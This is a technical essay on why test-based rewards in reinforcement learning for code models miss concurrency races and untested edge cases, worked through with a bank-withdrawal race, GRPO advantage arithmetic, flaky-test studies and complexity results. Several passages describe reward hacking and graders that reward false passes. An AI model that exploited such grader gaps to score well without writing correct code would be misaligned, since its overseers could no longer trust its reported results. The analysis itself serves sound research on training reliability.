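# Why concurrent and other hard-to-verify code resists reward-based training

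## Automatic rewards, concurrent programs and the argument in brief

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. It first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of existing code and prose. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from running the program on a set of tests.

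Automatic rewards suit tasks where a few test runs separate right programs from wrong ones. They work badly for concurrent programs, which have several strands of execution that run at the same time and share data. Such a program may work a thousand times and then fail because the strands took turns in a different order. Many sequential programs have a milder form of this problem, with errors that appear only on inputs nobody tried. A short argument concludes that reward-based training offers little reliable help with code like this. Parts of the argument are close to certain, but one premise is much less certain than the rest, and researchers disagree about how much would follow even if all of it were true.

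### From a test run to a reward

Automatic rewards for code predate the current generation of models. In their 2022 paper *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues ran programs written by a language model on unit tests (small checks, each with an input and its expected output) and gave each program one of four rewards: −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. A program that passes every test but is wrong on some untested input gets the same +1.0 as a program that is correct on every input.

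*Tulu 3* (2024), a published training recipe for language models, gave the method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Rewards had usually come from a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict human ratings. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then made the approach popular. Its developers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran each answer to a competition programming problem against predefined test cases. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce outputs that score well without being good.

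In one round of training, the developer picks a task, such as a problem statement with hidden tests attached. The model writes several independent attempts, called rollouts. A grader gives each rollout a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Many papers call the grader a verifier, although passing a test suite doesn't prove that a program is correct. An update then changes the model's weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so.

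Rollouts have since grown longer, but the reward has changed less. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, a 2026 system for training coding agents, has a model read a bug report, explore the repository, edit files and run tests, then rewards the model when the fix works. The training raised one small model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks that are also graded by tests. The same team audited public training sets and found that nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong patch. A wrong program that the grader rewards is called a false pass, and a correct program that it rejects is called a false fail.

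The update rule in common use is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect on a task. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same task. With G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

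$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more likely, a negative one less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts pass (16 is the group size in *DeepSeek-R1*). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If a single rollout passes, its advantage rises to about +3.87. In the usual form, where the grader scores only the finished output, the same number applies to every token, so nothing in the update singles out the line that made the program pass. A misplaced lock is one line among many.

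Now suppose that all 16 rollouts get the same reward. Every rᵢ equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the advantage is, strictly speaking, undefined, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out in its account of such "silent groups". Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero, and the task then contributes nothing to the update. (GRPO also has a term that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself, which still acts but carries no information about the task.) Silent groups are common when the pass rate is very low or very high. If the model passes a task 1% or 99% of the time, all 16 independent rollouts get the same reward in about 85% of groups. At a pass rate of 50%, this almost never happens.

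*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward and samples more tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. This avoids wasted updates, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the discarded tasks still require rollouts. The filter also cannot recover differences that the grader missed. If every rollout passes but half contain a concurrency error that the tests never trigger, the filter removes the task just as it would remove one the model had mastered.

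Partial credit has the same limit. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. Fewer groups gave no training signal, but the plain version could leave the trained model worse than all-or-nothing grading did, because too many tests were easy. For 53% of the problems in one training set, the model already passed over 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time each. Giving more weight to the hard tests fixed much of this and gained up to 8.83 percentage points over the methods used for comparison. But reweighting cannot penalise an error that no test triggers.

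### Two withdrawals from one account

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside other threads in the same program and shares memory with them. The order in which the threads' steps run is called the schedule, or interleaving. The operating system and the hardware normally determine this order, not the programmer, and it may differ from run to run. Programmers use locks to keep threads from interfering with each other. Only one thread can hold a given lock at a time, and any other thread that tries to take it has to wait.

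Take an account that holds 100, and two threads that each try to withdraw 80 with this code:

```
withdraw(amount):
    lock(m)
    enough = (balance >= amount)
    unlock(m)

    if not enough: return REFUSED

    lock(m)
    balance = balance - amount
    unlock(m)
    return PAID
```

Every access to the balance happens under the lock, and the code looks careful. If one thread finishes before the other begins, the late thread reads 20 and gets a refusal, which is right. Here is another schedule that the same code permits:

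| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 under the lock, releases it | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 under the lock, releases it | 100 |
| 3 | subtracts 80 under the lock | | 20 |
| 4 | | subtracts 80 under the lock | −60 |

Both threads report success, and the bank has paid out 160 from an account that held 100. The error occurs because the lock is free between the check and the subtraction, so the balance can change after a thread has checked it.

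This is a race condition, an error in which the result depends wrongly on the schedule. Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *CSE 374, Lecture 25*, define the term more broadly, as any dependence of the result on scheduling. By that definition, even a correct version of this program has a race condition, since the schedule decides which of the two threads gets the money. A grader therefore needs a statement of which outputs are acceptable, because running a program twice and comparing the outputs doesn't show whether a difference is an error.

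A data race is narrower and more mechanical than a race condition. It occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no synchronisation (such as a lock) forces one access to come before the other. The withdrawal code has a race condition but no data race, because the lock guards every access. Regehr's *Race Condition vs. Data Race* gives another example, a transfer between two accounts in which each step is safe in isolation but the whole can still create or destroy money. In teaching code from York University, each thread making a deposit copies the balance under a lock, adds to the copy with no lock held, and writes the copy back under the lock, so one deposit can erase the other. A program can also have a data race without a race condition. In another of Regehr's examples, threads set an "activity" flag on an account without synchronisation,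 which does no harm for the purpose he describes, an audit after all the threads have stopped.

Data races are comparatively easy to find automatically, as Regehr explains, because a tool only has to monitor memory accesses, whatever the program is for. Race conditions depend on what the application requires, in this case that the balance never falls below zero. A training grader that combines a test suite with a data-race detector will therefore still give the faulty withdrawal full marks, unless a test happens to run under a schedule that triggers the bug.

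The repair is to hold the lock across both steps:

```
withdraw(amount):
    lock(m)
    if balance < amount:
        unlock(m)
        return REFUSED
    balance = balance - amount
    unlock(m)
    return PAID
```

Now no other thread can act between the check and the subtraction. Under every schedule, the second thread to take the lock reads 20 and is refused. The two versions differ in little more than where the unlock is. With a single thread, they return the same answer for every balance and amount, so single-threaded tests cannot distinguish them.

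Holding locks for longer can cause deadlock, in which threads wait for one another in a circle and none can proceed. If each account has its own lock, this can happen when one thread transfers money from account X to account Y while another transfers from Y to X. Each thread locks the account it is paying from, then waits for the lock that the other holds. The University of Washington's *Lecture 27* notes use this example and point to the standard remedy, which is to number the locks and have every thread take the lower number first. Deadlock also depends on the schedule, so the faulty transfer works whenever the two calls do not overlap.

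### Hard to verify, hard to solve

A task that is hard to solve can still be easy to check, and the reverse. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality (which he calls low noise), and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly argues that a network can in effect practise a task that is verifiable.

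The withdrawal task meets most of these conditions. Nobody disputes what a correct account does, a test takes a fraction of a second, and a data centre can run thousands at once. But it fails the low-noise condition. The program is hard to verify by testing, yet easy to write, since a student who has had one lecture on locks can produce the repaired version. How hard a program is to verify depends on the method of checking. A person reading these few lines can spot the gap quickly, but reading gets much less reliable when the lock and the data it protects sit in different files.

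Wei acknowledges that some tasks become easy to check after preparatory work, such as a programming problem that has been given test cases with ample coverage. That is often a fair answer for sequential code. But a conventional test case fixes the input and leaves the schedule to the operating system, so writing more of them does not give the same assurance for concurrent code. Wei's remark that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works also seems too generous, because the layperson sees only one user's session on one schedule.

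Some concurrent programs, such as a queue that many threads share without locks, are hard to write as well as hard to check. A model may do badly on them simply because they are hard to write, so low scores on concurrent tasks do not by themselves show that the reward was at fault.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Training reinforces only differences that the grader detects.
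2. A concurrent program is correct only if it is right under every permitted schedule, and any program is correct only if it is right on every permitted input.
3. The tests that a training run can afford sample a small and biased part of those schedules and inputs.
4. Stronger checks cost too much, or need a specification (a statement of what the program must do, against which someone can judge it), or leave room for the model to game them.

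The conclusion is that the reward is weak or misleading for this part of programming.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the advantage formula, but it needs careful reading because detection is a matter of degree. If a test exposes a race in one run out of fifty, racy programs earn a slightly lower average reward than correct ones, and over enough rollouts that difference pushes the model toward correct programs. The push is not zero, though it may be tiny compared with the effect of other differences between good and bad rollouts.

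Premise 2 is an ordinary definition of correctness. Wang and colleagues define functional correctness as producing the expected output for all valid inputs, and the premise adds that this must hold under every schedule. Few real systems meet that standard, and software often ships with rare faults. An engineer might therefore argue against requiring correctness, but that wouldn't change the definition.

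Premise 3 is an empirical claim about both inputs and schedules. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) observes that a test suite covers only a fraction of the inputs a program may receive, so a model can pass it and remain wrong on the rest. On schedules, Mukherjee, Deligiannis and colleagues (2019) describe concurrency bugs as notoriously hard to detect and reproduce, and the set of possible interleavings as typically very large. That the tested sample is biased probably matters more than that it is small. A handful of tests can catch most wrong programs if the errors are spread evenly, but may miss them if the errors cluster in untested cases. For example, two threads as short as the withdrawals will often run one after the other, which is the harmless case.

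Premise 4 is the most disputed. It includes several kinds of check, each with a different weakness. Some tools control the schedule and search for bad orderings, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that the search rules in use were typically tuned to particular bug patterns, which limited them in practice. Formal proof covers every input, but it requires a specification and usually extra annotations, such as statements of what stays true on each pass through a loop. Learned graders are not tied to a fixed list of test inputs, but *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reports that training against them drifts towards outputs that score well without being correct.

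Checking time is a real constraint at the scale of these runs. The first training run in *DeepSeek-R1* graded 512 outputs in each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in all. If every output had been a program that needed an extra minute of checking, the run would have required roughly ten more years of machine time, which could be divided among many machines. That is a lot, but not obviously too much for a large laboratory. Specifications aren't always hard to write, either. For the account, "the balance never goes below zero, and each successful withdrawal removes exactly its amount" covers most of it. The premise holds only if every kind of check, alone or in combination, falls short on the same tasks.

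The conclusion is the other disputed part, and "weak" and "misleading" describe different failures. The reward is weak when right and wrong programs all get the same score, because the group then provides no training signal. It is misleading when wrong programs get a positive advantage. Suppose that of 16 rollouts on the withdrawal task, eight hold the lock properly, four release it too early and four do not compile. If the tests trigger no race, twelve rollouts score 1 and four score 0. The four racy programs then get the same advantage as the eight correct ones, about +0.58, so the update makes the race condition more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false passes.

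Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. The same survey covers some studies that found an imperfect grader good enough and others that found certain errors ruinous. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the conflict to the kind of error involved, above all to whether the model can learn to produce it at will. One could also accept all four premises and still object that a model does not learn about locks only from rewards on lock-related tasks. It has been trained on a great deal of concurrent code before reinforcement learning begins, and the habits it picks up on checkable tasks, such as tracing a program step by step and looking for the case that breaks it, may carry over to programs that no grader can check. If they carry over well, the model might write sound concurrent code even if the argument is right about how poor the reward is.

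## Why a passed test says little about a concurrent program

How much a model must rely on what it learned from other tasks depends on how often ordinary tests catch concurrency errors. Each test run covers only one schedule, while the program may allow a great many others, and some schedules occur more often than others.

### Counting schedules

Suppose that n threads each execute k steps, and that nothing can happen in the middle of a step. If any order were possible, the nk steps would have (nk)! arrangements. But each thread executes its own steps in a fixed order, so only one of the k! ways to arrange that thread's steps can occur. Dividing by k! once for each thread leaves this many schedules:

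$$\frac{(nk)!}{(k!)^n}$$

Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible schedules. Adding one step to each thread nearly quadruples the number, to 705,432. Four threads of ten steps each have about 4.7 × 10²¹, and a tool that tried a billion schedules per second would need roughly 150,000 years to try them all.

The formula is only a rough measure of difficulty. It can overstate the difficulty because locks rule out some of the orders it counts, and many others differ only in the sequence of steps that touch unrelated data, so they lead to the same result. It can also understate the difficulty because it counts schedules for a single input and assumes that all threads see memory change in the same order, which real processors do not guarantee. Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) point out in *Learning from Mistakes* that complete testing would have to cover every interleaving for every test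 input, which they call infeasible in practice.

In the faulty withdrawal, the account starts at 100 and two threads each try to withdraw 80. Each thread checks the balance and then either subtracts 80 or refuses, so the formula gives 4!/(2!)² = 6 possible orders, few enough to list in full.

| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checks | A subtracts | B checks | B refuses | 20 (right) |
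| B checks | B subtracts | A checks | A refuses | 20 (right) |
| A checks | B checks | A subtracts | B subtracts | −60 (wrong) |
| A checks | B checks | B subtracts | A subtracts | −60 (wrong) |
| B checks | A checks | A subtracts | B subtracts | −60 (wrong) |
| B checks | A checks | B subtracts | A subtracts | −60 (wrong) |

Four of the six orders give a wrong result. If the machine picked among them at random on each run, testing would work very well here, because ten runs in a row would all miss the error only about once in 59,000 tries.

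The threads' steps don't interleave at random. On a single core, the operating system typically lets a thread run for some milliseconds before switching to another. The check and the subtraction together take well under a microsecond, so a switch rarely falls between them. With several cores, the threads can run at the same time, but a program usually starts them one after the other, and the first has often finished before the second begins.

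As an invented but plausible example, suppose a thread takes 40 nanoseconds to get from its check to its subtraction, and the two threads reach their checks at times that differ by a random amount, up to 400 microseconds either way. The withdrawals go wrong only if the two checks fall within 40 nanoseconds of each other. The chance of that is 40 in 400,000, or 1 in 10,000, far below the 4 in 6 that a reader might infer from the table.

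### How many runs it takes

Let p be the chance that a single run exposes the error. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

To be 95% sure of catching the error, the tester needs (1 − p)ᴺ to be 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so N is about 3/p.

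If p is 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 runs. A hundred runs catch the error about 1% of the time, a thousand about 9.5%, and ten thousand about 63%. A grader that runs each program ten times will almost always pass the faulty withdrawal.

Thirty thousand runs are feasible for a program this small. A loop that repeats the pair of withdrawals every half a millisecond finishes them in 15 seconds. At that rate, testing the 5.3 million graded outputs in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example would take about two and a half years of machine time. Programs that are slow to set up take much longer to test. A test that spends two seconds starting a server before each run would need nearly 17 hours per program.

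A long run of passes also does not rule out failures. After 30,000 passes with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1 in 10,000 under the test conditions. A bank with a million such pairs of withdrawals a day could still overdraw up to a hundred accounts daily.

### A failure rate that moves with the machine

The value of p depends on the program, the machine, what else is running on the machine, and how the code was compiled, so treating it as a fixed property of the program, as above, is a simplification.

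Heavy load is the most familiar influence. Lu and colleagues explain that it makes threads compete for resources and makes the system switch between them more often, which raises the odds of a harmful order. The number of processors matters too. They cite a Mozilla browser bug whose reporter had seen the failure only once, never on any other machine, and guessed that the machine's dual processor was responsible.

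When machines differ, the formula can overstate the chance of catching an error, even if the average failure rate is right. Suppose an error appears once in 5,000 runs on half of the available machines and never on the other half, for an average of 1 in 10,000. Then 30,000 runs on one randomly chosen machine will catch the error only about half the time, because half the machines never show it. Spreading the same runs over many machines brings the chance back to about 95%.

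Observing a program also changes its timing. In the invented example, a 4-microsecond log write between the check and the subtraction widens the gap about a hundredfold and raises p to around 1%. If the write comes before the check instead, and the log has its own lock, the threads must queue for the log. The second thread then reaches its check at least 4 microseconds after the first, which has already subtracted by then, so the error never appears. A programmer who adds logging to find a race can therefore make the error disappear, then see it return when the logging is removed.

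Compilers and processors add another complication by reordering memory operations to save time. Suppose two threads each have a flag, initially down. Each thread raises its own flag and then reads the other's. If the other flag is down, the thread enters a section of code that only one thread should run at a time. Whichever thread reads last does so after both flags are up, so in every interleaving at least one thread stays out. On real hardware both can enter, because a processor may delay a thread's write until after its next read. Conrado and Pavlogiannis (2026), in *On the Decidability of Verification under Release/Acquire*, describe such optimisations as giving threads divergent views of the shared memory. They note that programs with only plain reads and writes cannot implement Peterson's and Dekker's classic protocols of this kind under Release/Acquire, a standard set of rules for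 when one thread's writes become visible to others.

This problem can affect code that shares memory without locks. The withdrawal code avoids it because it takes a lock around every access, and a lock also makes one holder's writes visible to the next. The x86, POWER and ARM processor families each follow their own memory rules (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2023, *How Hard is Weak-Memory Testing?*). A test on one family may therefore be unable to produce a result that another allows.

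Bugs with a p of exactly zero in the test environment are fairly common. In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 200 confirmed bugs in the core of the Linux operating system. They judged that 45% could not appear in the virtual machines normally used by Syzbot, the leading continuous testing service for the kernel, because the bugs depend on hardware or configurations that those machines lack. They also found that 27.5% appear only when particular interrupts occur, which are signals that make the processor pause its current work to handle something else. For a bug that the test machine cannot produce, 3/p is infinite. Much of this is specific to kernels, and a test machine could probably produce more of an ordinary application's bugs, but a training cluster also has a narrow range of hardware.

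### Failures that do not come back

When a sequential program fails a test, it normally fails the same way when rerun on the same input. A concurrent program's failure also depends on a schedule that nobody recorded. With a failure rate of one in 10,000 runs, a developer who has seen the error needs another 10,000 runs on average to see it again, provided nothing about the machine has changed.

In the bug reports that Lu and colleagues collected, programmers struggled to fix failures they could not reliably reproduce. One Mozilla developer, who worked on the browser full time, wrote that "I get this bug only once a day". In another case, programmers closed the report because they could not reproduce the failure, and fixed the bug only after somebody found a reliable way to trigger it. The programmers investigating the failure on the dual-processor machine gave up on reproducing it and submitted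 a patch based on a guess, which turned out to be wrong.

Without a reliable way to trigger an error, it is also hard to know whether a repair has worked. Among 57 Mozilla concurrency bugs, Lu and colleagues found 23 faulty patches that came before the final fix, six of which only made the original failure rarer. In one case, a thread could free a set of objects while another was still marking them, which crashed the program. The programmers added a flag so that the marking thread could first check whether the freeing had begun. But the freeing could still begin in the short gap between the check and the marking, the same gap as in the withdrawal, so they had to add a second flag.

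A patch like that is hard to tell from a real repair by running tests. If it cuts the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the grader needs about 300,000 clean runs to distinguish the two. With far fewer runs, the grader will usually reward the patch as well as the real repair.

The kernel bugs of this kind that Gong and colleagues studied went unfixed for an average of 1,258 days after they were introduced, compared with 765 days for typical kernel bugs. The researchers could establish how 85 of the bugs were found. People found 65.9% of those manually, and automated tools found the rest.

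### Correct code that fails

Timing also causes the opposite error, a false fail. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, even though the code is the same. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) inspected 201 changes that probably repaired flaky tests in 51 open-source projects, and identified the cause in 161 of them. In 74 cases, the test had started a background operation and not waited properly for the result. Another 32 involved threads that interfered with each other in some other way.

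One test in the database project HBase started a server, slept for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server needed three seconds on a busy machine, the test failed even though nothing was wrong with the server. The developers replaced the sleep with a call that waits until the server responds, and limited the whole test to 180 seconds.

Waiting for a condition works better than lengthening the sleep. Of the 74 tests that had not waited properly, developers patched 20 by adding or changing a sleep, and none of those patches removed the flakiness. They patched 42 with a call that waits for a condition, and 23 of those became fully reliable. The other 19 still had some time limit that a slow enough machine could exceed. Time limits are hard to avoid because without them a single test that hangs can block the entire suite.

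Time limits are especially unreliable for detecting deadlock, because a deadlocked program and a slow one look alike from outside. Lu and colleagues describe a version of the MySQL database in which a monitoring thread assumed a deadlock whenever another thread had waited too long for a lock, and then deliberately crashed the server. With 2,048 worker threads, long waits were normal, so the server kept crashing. A grader that infers deadlock from a time limit can also mistake a slow program for a deadlocked one.

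A training cluster that grades many programs at once may well be busy. Load makes a racy program more likely to fail, which helps expose the bug, but it also makes a correct program more likely to miss a time limit. A single failure under load could therefore come from either a race or a slow machine.

Rerunning a failed test does not resolve the ambiguity, because code with a real race can pass the rerun. Luo and colleagues reported in 2014 that Google reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if any rerun passed. About 73,000 of the company's 1.6 million daily test failures came from flaky tests, so it needed some filter of this kind. But a withdrawal that fails once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly pass the first rerun, so a grader with this policy would not penalize the race on the rare occasion when it appeared.

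The other policy is to run the program 30,000 times and reject it if any run fails. That catches the race 95% of the time. But if a correct program fails spuriously once in 100,000 runs, because of a missed time limit or a network error, the policy rejects about a quarter of correct programs. If spurious failures come once in a thousand runs, it rejects practically all of them. Finding rare races by repetition only works if spurious failures are much rarer than failures from the race, and errors from a noisy test harness carry over into the reward.

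Developers also can't simply drop flaky tests from the training set, because some of them catch races. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the repairs to flaky tests changed the program under test, either alone or along with the test, and that 94% of those program changes fixed a real bug.

### What the complexity results cover

Two results in theoretical computer science explain why nobody has built a fast checker that handles every concurrent program. Both are easy to over-read.

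The older one concerns a single finished run. Each thread has a log of its own reads and writes, with the values, but nobody recorded how the logs fit together. The question is whether the logs can merge into one order in which every read returns the latest value written to that location. If they can, the history is sequentially consistent. The history in the two-flag example is not, because each thread raised its flag and then saw the other's flag down, which no merged order allows.

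Gibbons and Korach showed in *Testing shared memories* (1997) that this question is NP-complete. Checking a proposed merged order is quick, but no known method always finds a valid one quickly, and the search time may grow exponentially with the length of the logs. Chakraborty and colleagues add that the problem stays NP-complete if either the number of threads or the number of memory locations is limited, but not if both are.

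With both limits in place the cost is often modest. Cantin, Lipasti and Smith (2005), in *The Complexity of Verifying Memory Coherence and Consistency*, give the running time for n operations, k threads and c locations as

$$O(n^k k^c)$$

For n operations, k threads and c locations, a search has to track how far it has got in each thread's log, which gives about nᵏ possibilities, and which thread last wrote to each location, which gives kᶜ. Multiplying the two gives 80,000 combinations for 100 operations, two threads and three locations, which is a trivial amount of work. With eight threads and twenty locations, the same 100 operations give about 10³⁴. The difficulty also depends on the memory model. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that under several weaker models, including variants of Release/Acquire and the rules for POWER processors, the problem remains NP-complete even with small fixed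 numbers of threads, locations and values.

Checking a run is hard when the order in which the writes took place wasn't recorded. Cantin and colleagues show that if the memory system supplies that order, checking a single location takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of operations. A tool that controls the schedule already has the order, so it avoids this difficulty. But even an instant check would cover only one run and leave other schedules untested.

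The second result is about all the runs of a program at once. Ramalingam's *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* (2000) concerns static analysis, which examines a program's text without executing it. He proved that no algorithm can, for every program, both match each procedure call with its own return and respect exactly the ordering that the synchronisation statements impose. This holds even for the simplest analysis problems.

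Most interesting questions about programs are undecidable, whether the programs are sequential or concurrent. For sequential code, the usual workaround is to ignore the data and track only the flow of control through calls and returns, which makes many questions answerable. This approach fails for concurrent code. Bonnet, Chadha and colleagues (2013) note in *Reachability under Contextual Locking* that it is undecidable whether two recursive threads can reach two given points at the same time, even when the analysis ignores the data and the threads synchronise only through locks.

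The same question becomes decidable for programs that follow certain ordinary habits. One is that every thread releases its locks in the reverse of the order in which it took them. Bonnet and colleagues proved that the question can also be answered, in polynomial time, if each procedure releases all the locks it takes before it returns and releases none that its caller holds. But they also found that with reentrant locks, which a thread may take again while already holding them, as in Java, the question is undecidable even without recursion.

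Weak memory can make it undecidable whether a program can reach a given state, such as one in which the balance is negative. If threads interleave in the simple way that the counting formula assumes, the question is decidable for programs whose threads have finitely many states, though answering it may take a great deal of computation. Under Release/Acquire it is undecidable, and Conrado and Pavlogiannis proved that this holds even for programs that use only plain reads and writes. For those programs, it becomes decidable again if the checker considers only executions with a limited number of switches between threads. Programs that also use atomic read-modify-write operations, which read and update a location in one indivisible step, need a limit on the number of those operations too.

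A tool can still check the withdrawal example completely, because it has only six orders. More generally, a program with a fixed number of threads, no recursion and a known limit on every loop has finitely many schedules for each input, and a tool can in principle check them all. NP-completeness and undecidability apply to unlimited families of programs, and someone who designs training tasks can keep the programs small. The number of schedules is a better guide than either theorem to whether a tool can check them all in practice, and four short threads can have 4.7 × 10²¹.

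### Most real bugs need few steps

Even that number may overstate the problem, because most of the schedules may not matter. Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, the Apache web server, Mozilla and the OpenOffice suite, programs with between one and four million lines of code. Of the 105 bugs, 101 needed no more than two threads, although the servers could run hundreds. About 92% were certain to appear if at most four memory accesses (or lock operations, for deadlocks) happened in a particular order. Two thirds of the non-deadlock bugs involved a single variable.

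If that holds generally, there are far fewer orders to test. Four threads of ten steps each have 40 steps in total, and there are 91,390 ways to choose four of those steps and 24 ways to order each choice. That makes at most 2.2 million four-step orders, compared with 4.7 × 10²¹ complete schedules, and each schedule covers many four-step orders. Lu and colleagues also conclude that testing small groups of accesses turns an exponential problem into a polynomial one and misses few of the bugs they studied.

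Later studies support the finding on threads. Gong and colleagues report that one or two threads were enough to trigger 98.5% of the kernel bugs they studied, though some of those also needed an interrupt at the right moment. Of the 32 tests that Luo and colleagues classed as flaky because of concurrency, 13 used more than two threads, but two would have been enough to reproduce every failure.

These figures warrant some caution because all three studies sampled bugs that somebody had noticed, understood and usually repaired. A bug that needs five threads and a dozen accesses in a precise order is less likely to be noticed and understood. Lu and colleagues argue that unreported bugs are probably less important, which seems fair for the users of a browser, but we still don't know how common such bugs are. The samples also don't include code written by language models, whose mistakes may have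 a different distribution.

Still, the evidence favours the view that few orders matter, so the problem with ordinary tests is which orders they run. The withdrawal error is typical of the sample, with two threads, one variable and four accesses. Ordinary runs miss it because they keep repeating the same harmless orders, and a scheduler that forces the rare ones could find it almost at once.

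## Why test suites miss edge cases

Even a sequential program, where thread scheduling can't cause bugs, usually has far more inputs than anyone can test. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to finish.

A biased choice of inputs can hide even a common error. Suppose a Java function finds the midpoint of two integers by adding them and halving the sum. If the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits, it wraps around and the answer has the wrong sign. That happens for about a quarter of all pairs, so ten pairs picked at random would miss the error only about 6% of the time. But people writing tests by hand tend to pick small numbers, like 2 and 8, which never trigger the error.

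Other errors affect so few inputs that random testing is nearly useless. In Java, the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 is −2,147,483,648, because the largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program assigns customers to 1,000 slots by dividing the absolute value of each customer's number by 1,000 and keeping the remainder. It gives slot −648, which doesn't exist, for that one number and works for all the others. A tester who knows about this behavior can find the error with one input, but finding it with 95% probability by random testing would take about 13 billion inputs, according to the 3/p rule for repeated runs.

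### What a long run of passes can establish

Random testing can show that failures are rare, but it would take too long to show that they are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software such as flight controls, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

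Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly testers found earlier bugs, but these also need far too much testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together about once in 10 million hours. They argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates, so the benefit of voting depends on assuming that the versions fail independently.

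Grading programs for training is easier than certifying an aircraft, because a grader only needs to give correct programs a higher average reward than wrong ones. A modest test suite can often do that. But the failure rate it estimates applies only to inputs like those it tested, and a program that almost never fails on everyday inputs may fail every time on inputs an attacker picks.

### Inputs, answers and requirements

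Tests miss errors for several reasons, though programmers tend to call any missed error an edge case. Often no test uses an input that triggers the error, as with the customer slots. Code coverage, the percentage of the program's code that the tests execute, is the usual measure, but it is weak because the slot calculation is a single line, and one test with any customer number covers it. Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of the checks, as the survey *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out, so a suite that runs every line and checks nothing has 100% coverage.

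Even with a good input, a tester still has to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, a difficulty that Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. For example, a program might look for the shortest delivery route through 30 addresses and return one that is 412 kilometres long. A tester can easily check that the route visits every address and has that length, but cannot easily check that no shorter route exists.

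Barr and colleagues list metamorphic testing as one remedy. It checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent. Dropping an address should never make the shortest route longer, so if the program now returns 415, up from the earlier result, at least one of the two results is wrong. A program whose routes are always 5% too long could still pass this check.

Sometimes nobody has decided what the right output is. A request to remove duplicate customers from a list may not say whether Ann@example.com and ann@example.com are the same customer, or which record to keep if their phone numbers differ. A tester can easily think of these cases, but two competent programmers may resolve them differently. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle, the standard for judging whether an output is correct, may differ from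 another's. Generating more test inputs doesn't settle which output is right.

### Finding the inputs that matter

The simplest remedy is to test at the limits of each range. For a 32-bit integer, that might mean the smallest value, −1, 0, 1 and the largest value. Using these five values for each of two arguments gives 25 pairs, which are enough to find the midpoint error. The smallest value alone exposes the slot error. But the tester has to know where the limits are, and some exist only in the code. If a sorting routine switches to a different algorithm above 64 items, a tester who has read only its description has no reason to try lists of 64 and 65 items. This is a problem in training because each rollout is a new program that may have its own limits, while the tests stay the same.

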